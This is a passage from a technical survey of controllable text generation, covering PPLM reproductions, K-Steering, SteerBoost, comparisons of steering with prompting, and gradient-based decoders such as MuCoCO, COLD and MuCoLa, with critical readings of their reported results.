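
*PPLM Revisited*, from the ICLR Blog Track, reran the published code with the prefix "The potato" and the military word list. With the default settings, only one of three passages contained a military word, and its context had more to do with cooking. After tuning as the original paper describes, all three contained military words, but the military content had no real connection to potatoes. Dathathri and colleagues had reported that PPLM can handle such odd pairings if the step size is two or three times larger. In the rerun, stronger steering did bring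 in the listed words, but it didn't guarantee a coherent passage about both subjects.

The reproduction also tried 400 random combinations of step size, KL penalty, fusion weight and the number of tokens after which PPLM stops its updates. For each combination, it generated five 20-token texts for each of 31 pairs of prompt and word list. Higher values of all four settings gave lower perplexity, while a smaller step size and a lower fusion weight gave more varied text. The blog post concludes that choosing the settings involves a trade-off between fluency and variety. However, some of the apparent gain in fluency may be repetition, because repetition lowers perplexity and a larger step size made PPLM repeat "experiment" over and over.

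Two word lists failed. The first contained question words and a question mark, and when PPLM used it without a prompt, none of the resulting texts were questions. When the list held only the question mark and the prompt was "What", PPLM wrote good questions, though not all of them ended in a question mark. The second list had 50 random entries from a machine-learning glossary, and it led to vaguely technical text that wasn't about machine learning. The prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" led to text about machine learning without any word list.

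PPLM's scoring rule favors common words, which is part of the problem. The machine-learning list mostly steered text toward "feature" and "dataset", its most common entries. A list of "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance" produced text mostly about sport until the experimenters gave the rarer words more weight. The experimenters judged only a handful of examples by eye, so these tests don't give failure rates. But they show that prompting often worked better than steering even on GPT-2, which wasn't trained to follow instructions.

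### K-Steering: classifier gradients in newer models

Dathathri and colleagues also combined three or four attributes at once, but published only sample texts. One sample, steered toward winter, politics, kitchens and positive sentiment, begins with Vladimir Putin signing a law on oil companies and then recommends frozen food. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduces K-Steering, a method for combining attributes that uses one classifier for all of them.

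The classifier is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It reads the model's hidden activations at one layer and gives a score g<sub>k</sub> for each attribute k. During generation, K-Steering computes a loss that falls when the wanted attributes T<sup>+</sup> score higher and rises when the unwanted ones T<sup>−</sup> do. It then moves the activations a against the gradient of that loss:

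$$a' = a - \alpha\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}(a), \qquad \mathcal{L}(a) = -\operatorname*{mean}_{k \in T^+} g_k(a) + \operatorname*{mean}_{k \in T^-} g_k(a)$$

K-Steering's update is simpler than PPLM's. Its classifier takes as input the same activations that the method changes, so the gradient passes only through the small classifier, not the language model. K-Steering also doesn't need PPLM's blended token, because it scores the text's current representation rather than a prediction of the next word. These differences avoid most of PPLM's computation, but K-Steering doesn't estimate what the model will write after the change.

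The hidden layers make the steering direction depend on the text. A linear score such as 2a₁ + a₂ has the gradient (2, 1) everywhere, so following it is the same as adding a fixed steering vector. A non-linear score such as a₁ × a₂ has the gradient (a₂, a₁), which changes with the activations. This matters most when steering for several attributes at once. The usual approach averages one fixed vector per attribute, which weakens each vector's effect and ignores how the attributes interact.

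Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on instruction-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMo 2). They built two datasets, one with six conversational tones and one with ten debating styles. Their main baseline was contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference between activations with and without the attribute. For each method, they searched for the largest step that still gave coherent text according to GPT-4o mini. They measured how much steering raised the probability of the wanted attributes according to a separate classifier applied to the model's last-layer activations.

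| Increase in classifier probability | CAA | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|
| One tone: OLMo / Llama / Mistral | 0.11 / 0.12 / 0.24 | 0.37 / 0.17 / 0.46 |
| Two tones: OLMo / Llama / Mistral | 0.13 / 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.09 |
| Three tones: OLMo / Llama / Mistral | 0.04 / 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.09 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| One debating style: OLMo / Llama | 0.43 / 0.02 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| Two debating styles: OLMo / Llama | 0.24 / 0.07 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
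| Three debating styles: OLMo / Llama | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.09 |

K-Steering is ahead in almost every comparison, with the largest leads for a single attribute. The paper claims a win for every model and number of attributes, but CAA is ahead on Mistral with two tones. A joint classifier ought to help most with three attributes at once, but there K-Steering raises the probability by at most nine percentage points.

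The measure favours K-Steering because the judging classifier has the same design and training procedure as the steering classifier, though it was trained on held-out activations and its gradients were not used for steering. It also scores the model's activations rather than its text, and scores on the two can differ. To check the results, Oozeer and colleagues took the attribute combination on which the methods differed most in each of the 15 settings and had a language model grade the outputs. The grader rated K-Steering higher in 10 of the 15, but rated CAA higher in three of the five settings with three attributes. For a single debating style on Llama, the classifier measured average gains of 0.56 and 0.02 for the two methods, while the grader gave them nearly the same grade, 0.37 and 0.38.

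The advantage also disappears when the steering acts on every layer instead of one. On six pairs of debating styles, one to encourage and one to avoid, both methods scored around 0.8 on a combined measure of steering and coherence. Each scored higher on two pairs, and they tied on the other two. Several small gradient steps at a single layer did about as well as one carefully chosen step across all layers, but took more computation. When the steps were too large, the text quickly became incoherent.

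K-Steering can remove a style as well. For this it reverses the part of the activation that lies along the gradient v of the unwanted style's score:

$$a' = a - 2\,\frac{a \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

If the activation is (3, 4) and the gradient points along the first axis, reflection gives (−3, 4). Reflection worked better than removal with a fixed vector on six of ten debating styles, but on the six tones it did no better and usually slightly worse.

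Steering did little harm to general ability. On 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the two models tested were as accurate with K-Steering as without steering, while CAA lowered accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. K-Steering shows that PPLM's basic idea works on newer models with much less computation. There is weaker evidence that its varying direction produces better text than a fixed vector does. The main experiments also left out the simplest alternative, asking the model for the tone.

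### Predicting when steering will succeed

Every steering method has a strength that must be set, and the right setting depends on the model, the attribute and the prompt. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this for fixed steering vectors in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. They generated 1.4 million texts by combining 150 target concepts, 50 prompts, three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, two ways of computing the vector and dozens of strengths. GPT-5 nano labelled each text a success, under-steered (the concept is missing) or over-steered (the text no longer answers the prompt coherently), and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

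Success rates were low, between 11 and 23 per cent depending on the model and the type of vector. These figures appear to pool all the strengths tested, including ones that are far too weak or too strong, so a user who tunes the strength for each case would do better. Steering succeeded 7 to 15 per cent of the time for formatting concepts, such as writing in capitals or including emojis, compared with 13 to 30 per cent for discourse behaviours, such as asking a clarifying question, and 13 to 27 per cent for personas and topics. Fan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors capture surface features of text less well than meaning. Of the concepts tested, formatting is the most like a specification, because a program can check whether a text is in capitals.

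The same paper introduces SteerBoost, which predicts whether steering will succeed, under-steer or over-steer before the model has generated the full text. The steered model generates up to six tokens, then SteerBoost runs the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the hidden activations. Because the tokens are identical, any difference comes from the steering. SteerBoost measures the size of the difference, how closely it follows the steering vector and how it changes from token to token. An ensemble of decision trees uses these measurements to make the prediction.

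For vectors computed as a difference of averages, the predictor's macro-F1 score was about 0.8 on concepts it had trained on and 0.72 on new ones. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each outcome, then averages across outcomes. A perfect score is 1.) The first two tokens carried more than three quarters of the useful information, and the direction of the shift mattered more than its size. The predictor recognised over-steering most easily, but it mistook 20 to 37 per cent of successes for under-steering, so it is far from a reliable pass-or-fail test.

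SteerBoost helps users find a good steering strength by ranking the candidates by their predicted chance of success, so that users generate full texts only for the most promising ones. Trying up to 20 strengths this way found a successful text for about 98 per cent of the cases that an exhaustive search could solve, with about 11 per cent of the generated tokens. A judge still has to check each finished text. Fan and colleagues tested only fixed vectors, so it remains unclear whether early activations predict the outcome equally well when a gradient changes the direction at every token.

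### Steering compared with prompting

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, tested whether control methods developed for models like GPT-2 still help once a model follows instructions. They released ConGenBench, a collection of 17 tasks, and used part of it to compare prompting with four control methods: FUDGE, DExperts, a DExperts variant called AIR, and NeuroLogic A*esque, which generates a continuation from each candidate token and checks whether it meets the constraint. For most tasks, each method continued 50 prompts, and three crowd workers scored each result from 1 to 10. The first author wrote the human answers. The table shows the main results on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, including a baseline that generates several texts and keeps the one a classifier scores highest.

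| | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.44 |
| Prompt only | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.53 |
| Prompt with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.55 |
| NeuroLogic A*esque | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 7.03 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 6.97 |
| Ranking by classifier | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 |

Prompting beat the other methods in every column and scored about as high as the human writer. Ashok and Póczos used plain requests as prompts and did not tune them. The world-news task even used PPLM's own 20 openings. Some margins are small, however, and on another task, sensationalist news writing, FUDGE scored 7.18, just below the plain prompt's 7.2 and above the prompt with examples.

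The benchmark did not include PPLM or any other method that uses gradients during generation, so it doesn't directly test whether PPLM would beat a prompt on these tasks. The result makes that unlikely, though, because FUDGE and DExperts are similar methods with the same goal.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) report in *Steer Like the LLM* that methods that change activations still struggle to outperform prompting. They suggest this is because most of these methods apply the same strength at every token, while the effect of a prompted instruction varies. To measure that effect, they ran the same response through a model with and without a steering instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations at each token. An instruction to be sycophantic had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. PPLM's classifier version has a similar weakness, since its normalisation gives every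 gradient step the same length.

Heyman and Vandeputte then trained small modules to imitate the effect of a prompt. Each module adds a fixed vector z to the activations A, as usual, but computes how strongly to apply it from the activations themselves:

$$A' = A + \alpha\,\lambda(A)\,z, \qquad \lambda(A) = \max(0,\; w \cdot A + b)$$

Here w and b are learned, and λ is zero wherever the module predicts that no push is needed. These modules outperformed existing activation-steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them, AxBench (a general test of steering methods) and a test of persona steering. However, they learned from prompted examples and use no gradients during generation.

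Steering is still useful where prompting is awkward. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that a malicious input can override a prompt, and that some behaviours are hard to produce consistently with instructions. Steering strength can also be set to any value. But unlike prompting, this kind of steering needs access to the model's internals.

Prompted models also violate specifications. Ashok and Póczos also asked for outputs with fixed counts of words, sentences or parts of speech and checked them with a program. On toxicity-test prompts, the prompted Mistral model, which had matched a human writer on positive sentiment, wrote exactly two sentences 92 per cent of the time, but exactly five words only 12 per cent of the time and exactly ten words 14 per cent. NeuroLogic A*esque scored 100 per cent on two sentences, 3 per cent on five words and 9 per cent on ten. Prompting, NeuroLogic A*esque and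 ranking all failed every time when the requirement was exactly two verbs. The Mistral model has 7 billion parameters and was released in 2023, so current models may do better.

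## How can gradients revise a whole sentence at once?

PPLM can change only the text that GPT-2 has not yet written. A whole-sequence method starts from a complete draft. It represents every token by a vector of real numbers and revises all the vectors together, following the gradient of one score that covers both fluency and the requirements on the text. After a hundred to two thousand revisions, it turns the vectors into words. MuCoCO (2021), COLD (2022) and MuCoLa (2022) all work this way. In their own papers' tests, they mostly matched or beat the left-to-right methods of the time on control, but they were slow and the texts were short.

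### Requirements on the finished text

Some requirements are hard to judge from half a sentence, such as whether a translation means the same as its source or whether the middle of a story leads to its ending. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a story whose narrator buys red shoes in the first sentence and ends up with a white pair without heels in the last. The missing middle sentence has to explain the change. GPT-2 was given only the first sentence and continued with a remark about wearing the shoes to the beach. COLD was also given the ending and wrote "I was going to buy heels but they were out of stock."

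A left-to-right method can't go back to change an early word that a later one makes unsuitable. It also needs a score for unfinished text, which FUDGE's classifier supplies for categories such as formal and informal. Kumar, Malmi and colleagues (2021), who developed MuCoCO, argue in *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* that scoring unfinished text does not extend to real-valued measures, such as how close two sentences are in meaning, and that it takes more computation with every requirement.

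### Energy functions

An energy function combines everything wanted from a text x into one number, and lower is better:

$$E(x) = -\log p(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is low for text that the base model finds probable. Each f<sub>i</sub> measures how badly the text misses one requirement, and the weight λ<sub>i</sub> sets how much that counts. An energy function also defines a probability distribution over texts:

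$$q(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}$$

Here Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts, so the probabilities add up to one.

This includes the Bayesian target as a special case. If the only requirement is an attribute, with f(x) = −log p(a|x) and a weight of 1, then exp(−E(x)) equals p(x) p(a|x). In the "The chicken was" example, the energies are 1.71 for "delicious", 2.81 for "dry" and 3.00 for "raw", and q gives the same 62, 21 and 17 per cent as before. A weight of 2 gives the sharpened version. An energy function can also include any other differentiable measure, such as the distance between a draft and a reference sentence, even if it isn't a probability.

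Gradient methods don't need Z, which nobody can compute for real text because it requires the energy of every possible text. Z is the same for every text, so its gradient is zero and the gradient of log q is the negative gradient of E.

### Langevin dynamics and its noise

Plain gradient descent on the energy moves a draft downhill until it reaches a low point, and from the same start it always reaches the same one. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every step:

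$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \tilde{x} - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde{x}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\; z$$

The tilde marks a draft made of real-valued vectors, η is the step size, z is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution, and β sets the amount of noise.

A one-number "draft" x with energy E = x²/2 shows the effect of noise. With a step size of 0.1 and no noise, each step multiplies x by 0.9, so x shrinks toward 0. With noise at β = 1, x keeps scattering around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.03. This is close to the standard normal distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−x²/2), or exp(−E), so the process visits low-energy values more often than high-energy ones, in nearly the right proportions. With β = 0.05, the standard deviation drops to about 0.23 and the process behaves almost like plain descent.

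The noise lets the method draw varied samples instead of finding a single optimum. It can also move a draft out of a poor local minimum when a better one is nearby. Both COLD and MuCoLa start with a lot of noise and reduce it as they go, which helps them settle on fluent text but makes their samples match the target distribution less exactly.

Gradients need continuous values, so each method also needs vectors to stand in for tokens (the continuous relaxation) and a way to turn those vectors back into text (the discretisation).

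| | MuCoCO | COLD | MuCoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at each position | Probability of every vocabulary token | Logit of every vocabulary token | One token embedding |
| Noise | None | Decreasing | Decreasing |
| Requirements | Thresholds | Fixed weights | Thresholds |
| Choice of tokens | Most probable token | Highest logit among the base model's top k | Nearest token, after every step |
| Steps | 100 | 2,000 | Up to 250 |

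### MuCoCO: thresholds and Lagrange multipliers

MuCoCO begins with equal probabilities for all tokens at every position. At each step it rounds every position to its most probable token, so the base model and the scorers receive real tokens. When it computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and applies the slopes to the probabilities, a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. It then multiplies each probability by exp(−ηg), where η is the step size and g is that token's slope, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This keeps every probability positive. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and slopes of −1, 0 and 1, a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18.

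MuCoCO's main contribution is how it handles several requirements. It makes the text as probable as possible under the base model, subject to each f<sub>i</sub> staying at or below a threshold ε<sub>i</sub>. Kumar and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding a weighted sum. Searching for the weights takes a lot of work, and a good compromise may not win under any weighting. Suppose three candidate texts have losses of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two measures. No weighting selects the middle text, because for any weights that add up to one it scores 6, while the better of the other two scores 5 or less. If the second loss is instead limited to 7, the middle text has the lowest first loss of the texts that qualify. In a translation experiment with a similarity requirement, every fixed weighting the researchers plotted lowered one loss but not the other.

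To apply the thresholds, MuCoCO uses Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that change during the search:

$$L(x, \lambda) = -\log p(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(f_i(x) - \varepsilon_i), \qquad \lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_2\,(f_i(x) - \varepsilon_i)\big)$$

The text moves down the gradient of L while the multipliers move up it. A multiplier grows while the text violates its threshold and shrinks toward zero once the text complies. These updates alone tend to overshoot, because a large multiplier keeps affecting the text for some time after the text complies, then reaches zero, and the text drifts back into violation. MuCoCO reduces these swings by using λ<sub>i</sub> + (f<sub>i</sub> − ε<sub>i</sub>) as the effective weight, which changes immediately with the size of the violation.

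Early versions of MuCoCO also met their thresholds quickly by producing disfluent text that the classifiers wrongly accepted. MuCoCO therefore starts with loose thresholds and tightens them. For formality, the limit on −log p(formal) starts at 10, which almost any text meets. Between steps 40 and 80, the limit falls to 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoCO on 1,312 informal sentences that a model had to make formal. An external classifier judged 78 per cent of the model's ordinary outputs formal, compared with 85 per cent with FUDGE and 93 per cent with MuCoCO. With formality as the only requirement, similarity to the original sentence fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. Adding two similarity requirements raised it to 0.71, with 92 per cent of outputs still formal and slightly better fluency. These figures support combining requirements, although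 the classifier still judged 8 per cent of outputs informal.

Formality in translation was harder to control. For 1,360 French subtitles whose ordinary English translations were all informal, FUDGE made 6 per cent formal and MuCoCO 30 per cent. MuCoCO also lowered BLEU, which measures word overlap with human translations, from 42.1 to 37.5. Adding a similarity requirement raised BLEU to 39.8 but reduced the formal share to 23 per cent. MuCoCO still missed the requested style in most sentences, partly because when no draft meets all the thresholds, it returns the one to which the translation model assigns the highest probability.

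MuCoCO adds no noise, so it produces one output for each input and length. That suits translation but not open-ended writing, where users may want several different texts.

### COLD: noise and fixed weights

COLD stores a full set of vocabulary logits at each position and updates them with Langevin dynamics. It starts from the logits of GPT-2's own most likely continuation. The softmax of these logits is a blend of tokens, and GPT-2 reads the corresponding blend of embeddings, as in PPLM's classifier version. COLD's fluency term compares that blend with GPT-2's prediction at every position:

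$$f_{\mathrm{LM}}(\tilde{x}) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(v \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})\,\log \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{x}_t)(v)$$

This term is low when each position gives high probability to the tokens that GPT-2 predicts there. For the story task, Qin and colleagues add three terms. One uses a model trained to predict text from right to left, so that the draft also fits the sentence after it. Another measures how well GPT-2 predicts the given ending from the draft, and the last rewards words shared with the ending.

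Qin and colleagues chose the weights on development data and kept them fixed throughout. They gave 0.5 to fluency in the two directions, 0.48 to predicting the ending and 0.02 to shared words. The terms have different scales, so their weights don't measure their importance. Removing only the shared-words term lowered human ratings of overall coherence from 2.83 to 2.69. Removing only the ending-prediction term instead, which had 24 times the weight, lowered them to just 2.77.

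Picking the highest logit at each position at the end can give disfluent text, because the competing terms pull against fluency. COLD therefore works from left to right through the finished draft. At each position GPT-2 lists its k most likely tokens given the words already chosen, and COLD takes the one with the highest logit in its draft:

$$x_t = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{v \,\in\, \text{top-}k} \tilde{x}_t(v)$$

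For keyword tasks, it adds the required words to the list. A small k keeps the text grammatical but limits how much of the revised draft is kept in the output. Raising k from 2 to 100 lowered the grammar rating from 4.38 to 3.80 on a five-point scale, but overall coherence changed little.

The table gives the story results on 200 test cases, with ratings from 1 to 5. DELOREAN is an earlier gradient method that alternates forward and backward passes over a draft.

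| | Grammar | Fits the beginning | Fits the ending | Overall coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, beginning only | 4.57 | 3.95 | 2.68 | 2.70 |
| DELOREAN | 4.30 | 4.23 | 2.83 | 2.87 |
| COLD | 4.44 | 4.00 | 3.06 | 2.96 |

COLD improved most in fitting the ending, where whole-text revision ought to help. However, its overall gain over DELOREAN is only 0.09 points, and the annotators agreed only moderately. COLD also generated 16 candidates per story and chose among them by the perplexity of the combined text, so some of its advantage over plain GPT-2 may come from selection. A rating of 2.96 out of 5 still means that many of the middle sentences didn't connect the story well.

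In a second test, COLD rewrote a story's ending to suit a changed beginning while keeping as much of the original as possible. It matched DELOREAN on preserving the original (1.82 against 1.81 on a three-point scale) and scored higher on coherence (2.12 against 1.92). Plain GPT-2 scored highest on coherence, at 2.30, but it did not use the original ending.

### MuCoLa: embeddings and thresholds

MuCoLa combines COLD's noise with MuCoCO's thresholds and uses a much smaller draft. Each position holds one embedding, which is 1,280 numbers for GPT-2 Large, instead of a value for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. After every noisy gradient step, MuCoLa replaces each vector with the nearest token embedding:

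$$\tilde{e} \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\tilde{e} - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde{e}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta}\; z\big), \qquad \mathrm{Proj}(u) = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{e\,\in\,\text{vocabulary}} \lVert e - u \rVert$$

Kumar and colleagues found that without this projection, most low-energy drafts were garbled. The vectors drifted to points between real tokens, where the models' scores were good but meaningless. But projection leaves the text unchanged when a step is too small to reach another token.

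The base model and the scorers must use the same embeddings, so a user can't simply plug in any existing classifier. For toxicity, the researchers replaced the input embeddings of RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, with GPT-2's and retrained it to recognise toxic comments, reaching about 93 per cent accuracy.

MuCoLa limits the classifier's toxicity probability, p(toxic), to 0.01 instead of giving it a fixed weight. Suppose draft A has a log-probability of −40 and a p(toxic) of 0.30, and draft B has −42 and 0.005. Only B meets the limit. With a fixed weight of 5 on p(toxic), however, the energies are 41.5 for A and 42.0 for B, so the toxic draft is preferred because its energy is lower. B has the lower energy only when the weight exceeds about 6.8. If the clean draft's log-probability for another prompt were 4 lower than the toxic draft's instead of 2, the weight would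 have to exceed about 13.6, so a weight that works for one prompt can fail for the next.

With a threshold, A violates the requirement by 0.29, and its multiplier grows by that amount at every update of size 1. After 24 updates it has passed 6.8 and the energy favours B. B complies, so the multiplier starts to fall, and once it reaches zero only fluency affects the text. A fixed weight would keep pushing B's toxicity score lower even though it is already acceptable. (MuCoLa actually applies its classifier thresholds to logarithms of probabilities, which changes the numbers but not the principle.)

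MuCoLa also sets a threshold for keywords. For a required word w, it picks a position that is already close to w's embedding and measures the remaining distance. Projection leaves a real token at every position, so the distance can fall below the threshold only if one of those tokens is w. Meeting the threshold is therefore equivalent to including w, and because the distance is smooth, gradients can be used to reduce it. Kumar and colleagues support the equivalence with a partly formal argument and checks on the embedding tables they used, not a general proof.

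MuCoLa's noise schedule favours the base model's most probable texts over typical ones, so its outputs are only roughly samples from the base model. The MuCoLa paper describes them as such samples because the energy reduces to −log p(x) once all the multipliers reach zero. But the schedule lowers β from 5 to 0.05 over the first 100 steps and keeps it there. In the standard theory, Langevin dynamics at a constant β samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−E/β). A long run at 0.05 would therefore raise every probability to the 20th power, so that a text three times as probable as another would become about 3.5 billion times as probable. MuCoLa's runs are too short for the effect to become that large.

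### Results on toxicity and sentiment

In their toxicity experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 non-toxic prompts and generated 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, a separate service, scored the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5, the average of each prompt's highest score, and perplexity.

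| | At least one toxic continuation | Average maximum score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 |
| FUDGE | 0.371 | 0.437 | 12.97 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.20 |
| MuCoLa | 0.088 | 0.308 | 29.92 |

MuCoLa cut the first figure from 0.520 to 0.088. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, the risk per continuation would have fallen from about 2.9 to 0.4 per cent. DExperts did slightly worse on this figure and slightly better on average maximum score. When human judges compared the two directly, they mostly saw no difference in toxicity. They preferred MuCoLa in 8.5 per cent of judgements and DExperts in 9.5 per cent.

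MuCoLa's clearer advantage is that its perplexity is the closest to plain GPT-2's, but the paper reports GPT-2's perplexity inconsistently. The table lists it as 25.45, while the caption gives 38.6, which would make DExperts the closest. The 38.6 also appears in the sentiment results, so it is probably a copying error.

Kumar and colleagues also varied the threshold on 100 of the prompts:

| Limit on p(toxic) | At least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct-1 |
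|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.268 | 32.1 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | 33.0 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.158 | 31.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.094 | 28.8 | 0.55 |

Toxicity fell steadily as the limit became stricter, and perplexity did not rise. Variety fell slightly, so there may be a trade-off between control and variety. Even under the strictest limit, 9.4 per cent of prompts still had a toxic continuation. This can happen because the steering classifier and Perspective API disagree about a text, or because an output never met the limit.

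The sentiment test used 300 continuations of 20 tokens each. When MuCoLa required both a movie-review classifier and a Yelp classifier to label the text positive, three external classifiers labelled 91 to 96 per cent of its outputs positive. With the movie-review classifier alone, the range was 78 to 88 per cent. For plain GPT-2, the two strictest external classifiers labelled at most 48 per cent of outputs positive, and the most lenient labelled 61 per cent. GeDi scored higher than MuCoLa, at 96 per cent or more, but its perplexity was 269, compared with 29 for MuCoLa and 39 for plain GPT-2.

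### Results on required words

In the CommonGen test, a model must write a sentence containing a given set of everyday words, such as "dog", "catch", "frisbee" and "throw". Both papers compare their method with NeuroLogic, a left-to-right search algorithm built to satisfy word requirements. Human fluency ratings run from 1 to 3.

| | Coverage | Required words present, average | Human fluency | Perplexity |
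|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 99.7% | 4.49 | 2.29 | 23.50 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 4.24 | 2.07 | 54.98 |
| NeuroLogic | 91.0% | 3.30 | 2.53 | 28.61 |

The coverage column mixes two measures. The MuCoLa paper defines coverage as the share of outputs that contain all the required words, but the 94.5 per cent it lists for COLD is what Qin and colleagues define as the average share of required words present. A sentence with three of its four required words scores 75 per cent on Qin and colleagues' measure but counts as a failure under the MuCoLa definition. The share of COLD's outputs that contain all the required words is therefore probably lower than 94.5 per cent.

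NeuroLogic's row is also doubtful, because its two numbers imply about 3.6 required words per set, while COLD's imply about 4.5. Either the two methods ran on different sets or one of the numbers is wrong. The table is therefore weak evidence for the exact margins, though MuCoLa's near-perfect coverage fits its other results. In English-to-German translation with one to three required terms per sentence, MuCoLa included every term, compared with 97.2 per cent for NeuroLogic and 85.3 per cent without any requirement, and BLEU didn't fall.

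MuCoLa also made several attempts at each set of keywords, generating drafts of 10, 20 and 40 tokens with three restarts for each length. It kept the compliant draft with the lowest perplexity. A single run would succeed less often.

Human readers preferred NeuroLogic's sentences even though MuCoLa's had lower perplexity. (The ratings of NeuroLogic and COLD match those in the COLD paper exactly, so MuCoLa's probably came from a different group of annotators.) MuCoLa's published samples help explain the preference, as they show that it was much easier to include the required words than to use them naturally. One begins "The bean pour bowl roast is a machine", which uses all five required words but makes little sense. In another, "wood" appears only inside "wooded".

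### Length, repetition and speed

All three methods fix the number of tokens in a draft before they start. MuCoCO takes the length of the ordinary output and tries every length from five tokens shorter to five longer. COLD writes ten tokens in the story task and lets GPT-2 finish the sentence, while MuCoLa does something similar for keywords. Nothing steers the words added at the end. This is harmless when the draft only has to include a certain word and already does, but the added words could change the sentiment or add an insult.

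MuCoLa's text became repetitive at 50 tokens. One continuation of "Once upon a time" twice calls its narrator a big fan of *The Big Lebowski* and then breaks off. With the movie-review classifier, MuCoLa's distinct-2 score was 0.68 and its perplexity was 15, compared with 0.92 and 36 for plain GPT-2. Kumar and colleagues attribute the repetition to MuCoLa's search for high-probability text. A requirement that discourages repetition might help, but they left this for later work.

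Decoding with MuCoLa took 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary left-to-right generation. MuCoCO needed about 90 minutes for 1,200 sentences, while FUDGE took 20 minutes and an ordinary search took 2 to 5. COLD took 33.6 seconds per sample with the largest GPT-2, and it drew 32 samples for each rewritten story ending, which would take about 18 minutes at that rate. Memory also limits the length of the text. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card with one classifier, MuCoLa could handle 500 tokens, while a version with vocabulary-sized vectors ran out of memory beyond 20.

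Sometimes a MuCoLa run never settles on a text and has to restart. If the restarts also fail, it returns an ordinary GPT-2 sample, which may not meet the requirements. This keeps the output fluent, but anyone who needs every text to comply would have to check it afterwards. Runs usually failed when requirements conflicted, such as positive sentiment with a typically negative word.

### Later work on larger models

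Pynadath and Zhang argue that these methods struggle to balance fluency with control because they sample in continuous space, and tests on a newer model point to a similar weakness. SEA, a 2025 method, applies Langevin dynamics to the logits of a response, using the gradient of a reward model that scores response quality. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, compared SEA with simple selection on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct.

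| | Unsteered | SEA | Best of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers under attack | 54.0% | 42.2% | 34.3% |
| Helpfulness, scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.03 | 7.34 | 8.67 |
| Accuracy on science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 84.0% | 87.8% | 92.8% |

SEA made the model safer and more accurate but less helpful. Choosing the best of 64 ordinary samples did better than SEA on all three tests. Lin and Zhang report that changing the logits directly often made the text incoherent.

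Their own method uses the reward gradient during left-to-right generation. When the model is uncertain about the next token, the method inserts one chosen using the gradient and lets the model continue. It tries several such continuations and keeps the one with the highest reward. *GradCuit* (2026) describes another 2025 method, LatentSeek, which optimises vectors for only the first tokens of an answer and leaves the rest to ordinary generation.

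## What is lost when continuous vectors are turned back into words?

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but the smallest possible change to a text is replacing one token. COLD and MuCoLa search among continuous vectors and then convert them to tokens. This conversion can undo useful steps or drop a required word, and it also distorts how often each text comes up. Two later methods, BOLT and DAB, avoid part of the problem by having the language model write every draft from left to right and using gradients only to bias its choices.

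### Steps too small to change a word

Suppose token A's embedding is at (0, 0) and token B's is at (1, 0). The draft contains A, and the gradient points toward B. A step of 0.3 moves the vector to (0.3, 0), which is still closer to A, so MuCoLa's projection to the nearest token returns it to (0, 0). Without noise, each later step starts from the same place with the same gradient, so the text never changes.

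To reach B, a single step has to cross the midpoint at 0.5, and noise can supply the missing 0.2. With a step size of 0.1, MuCoLa's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 in each direction at the start of a run (β = 5) and 0.1 at the end (β = 0.05), so the chance of crossing falls from about 42 per cent per step to 2.3 per cent. Noise is a crude remedy, though, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other tokens around A, and noise can just as easily carry the vector to an unrelated one.

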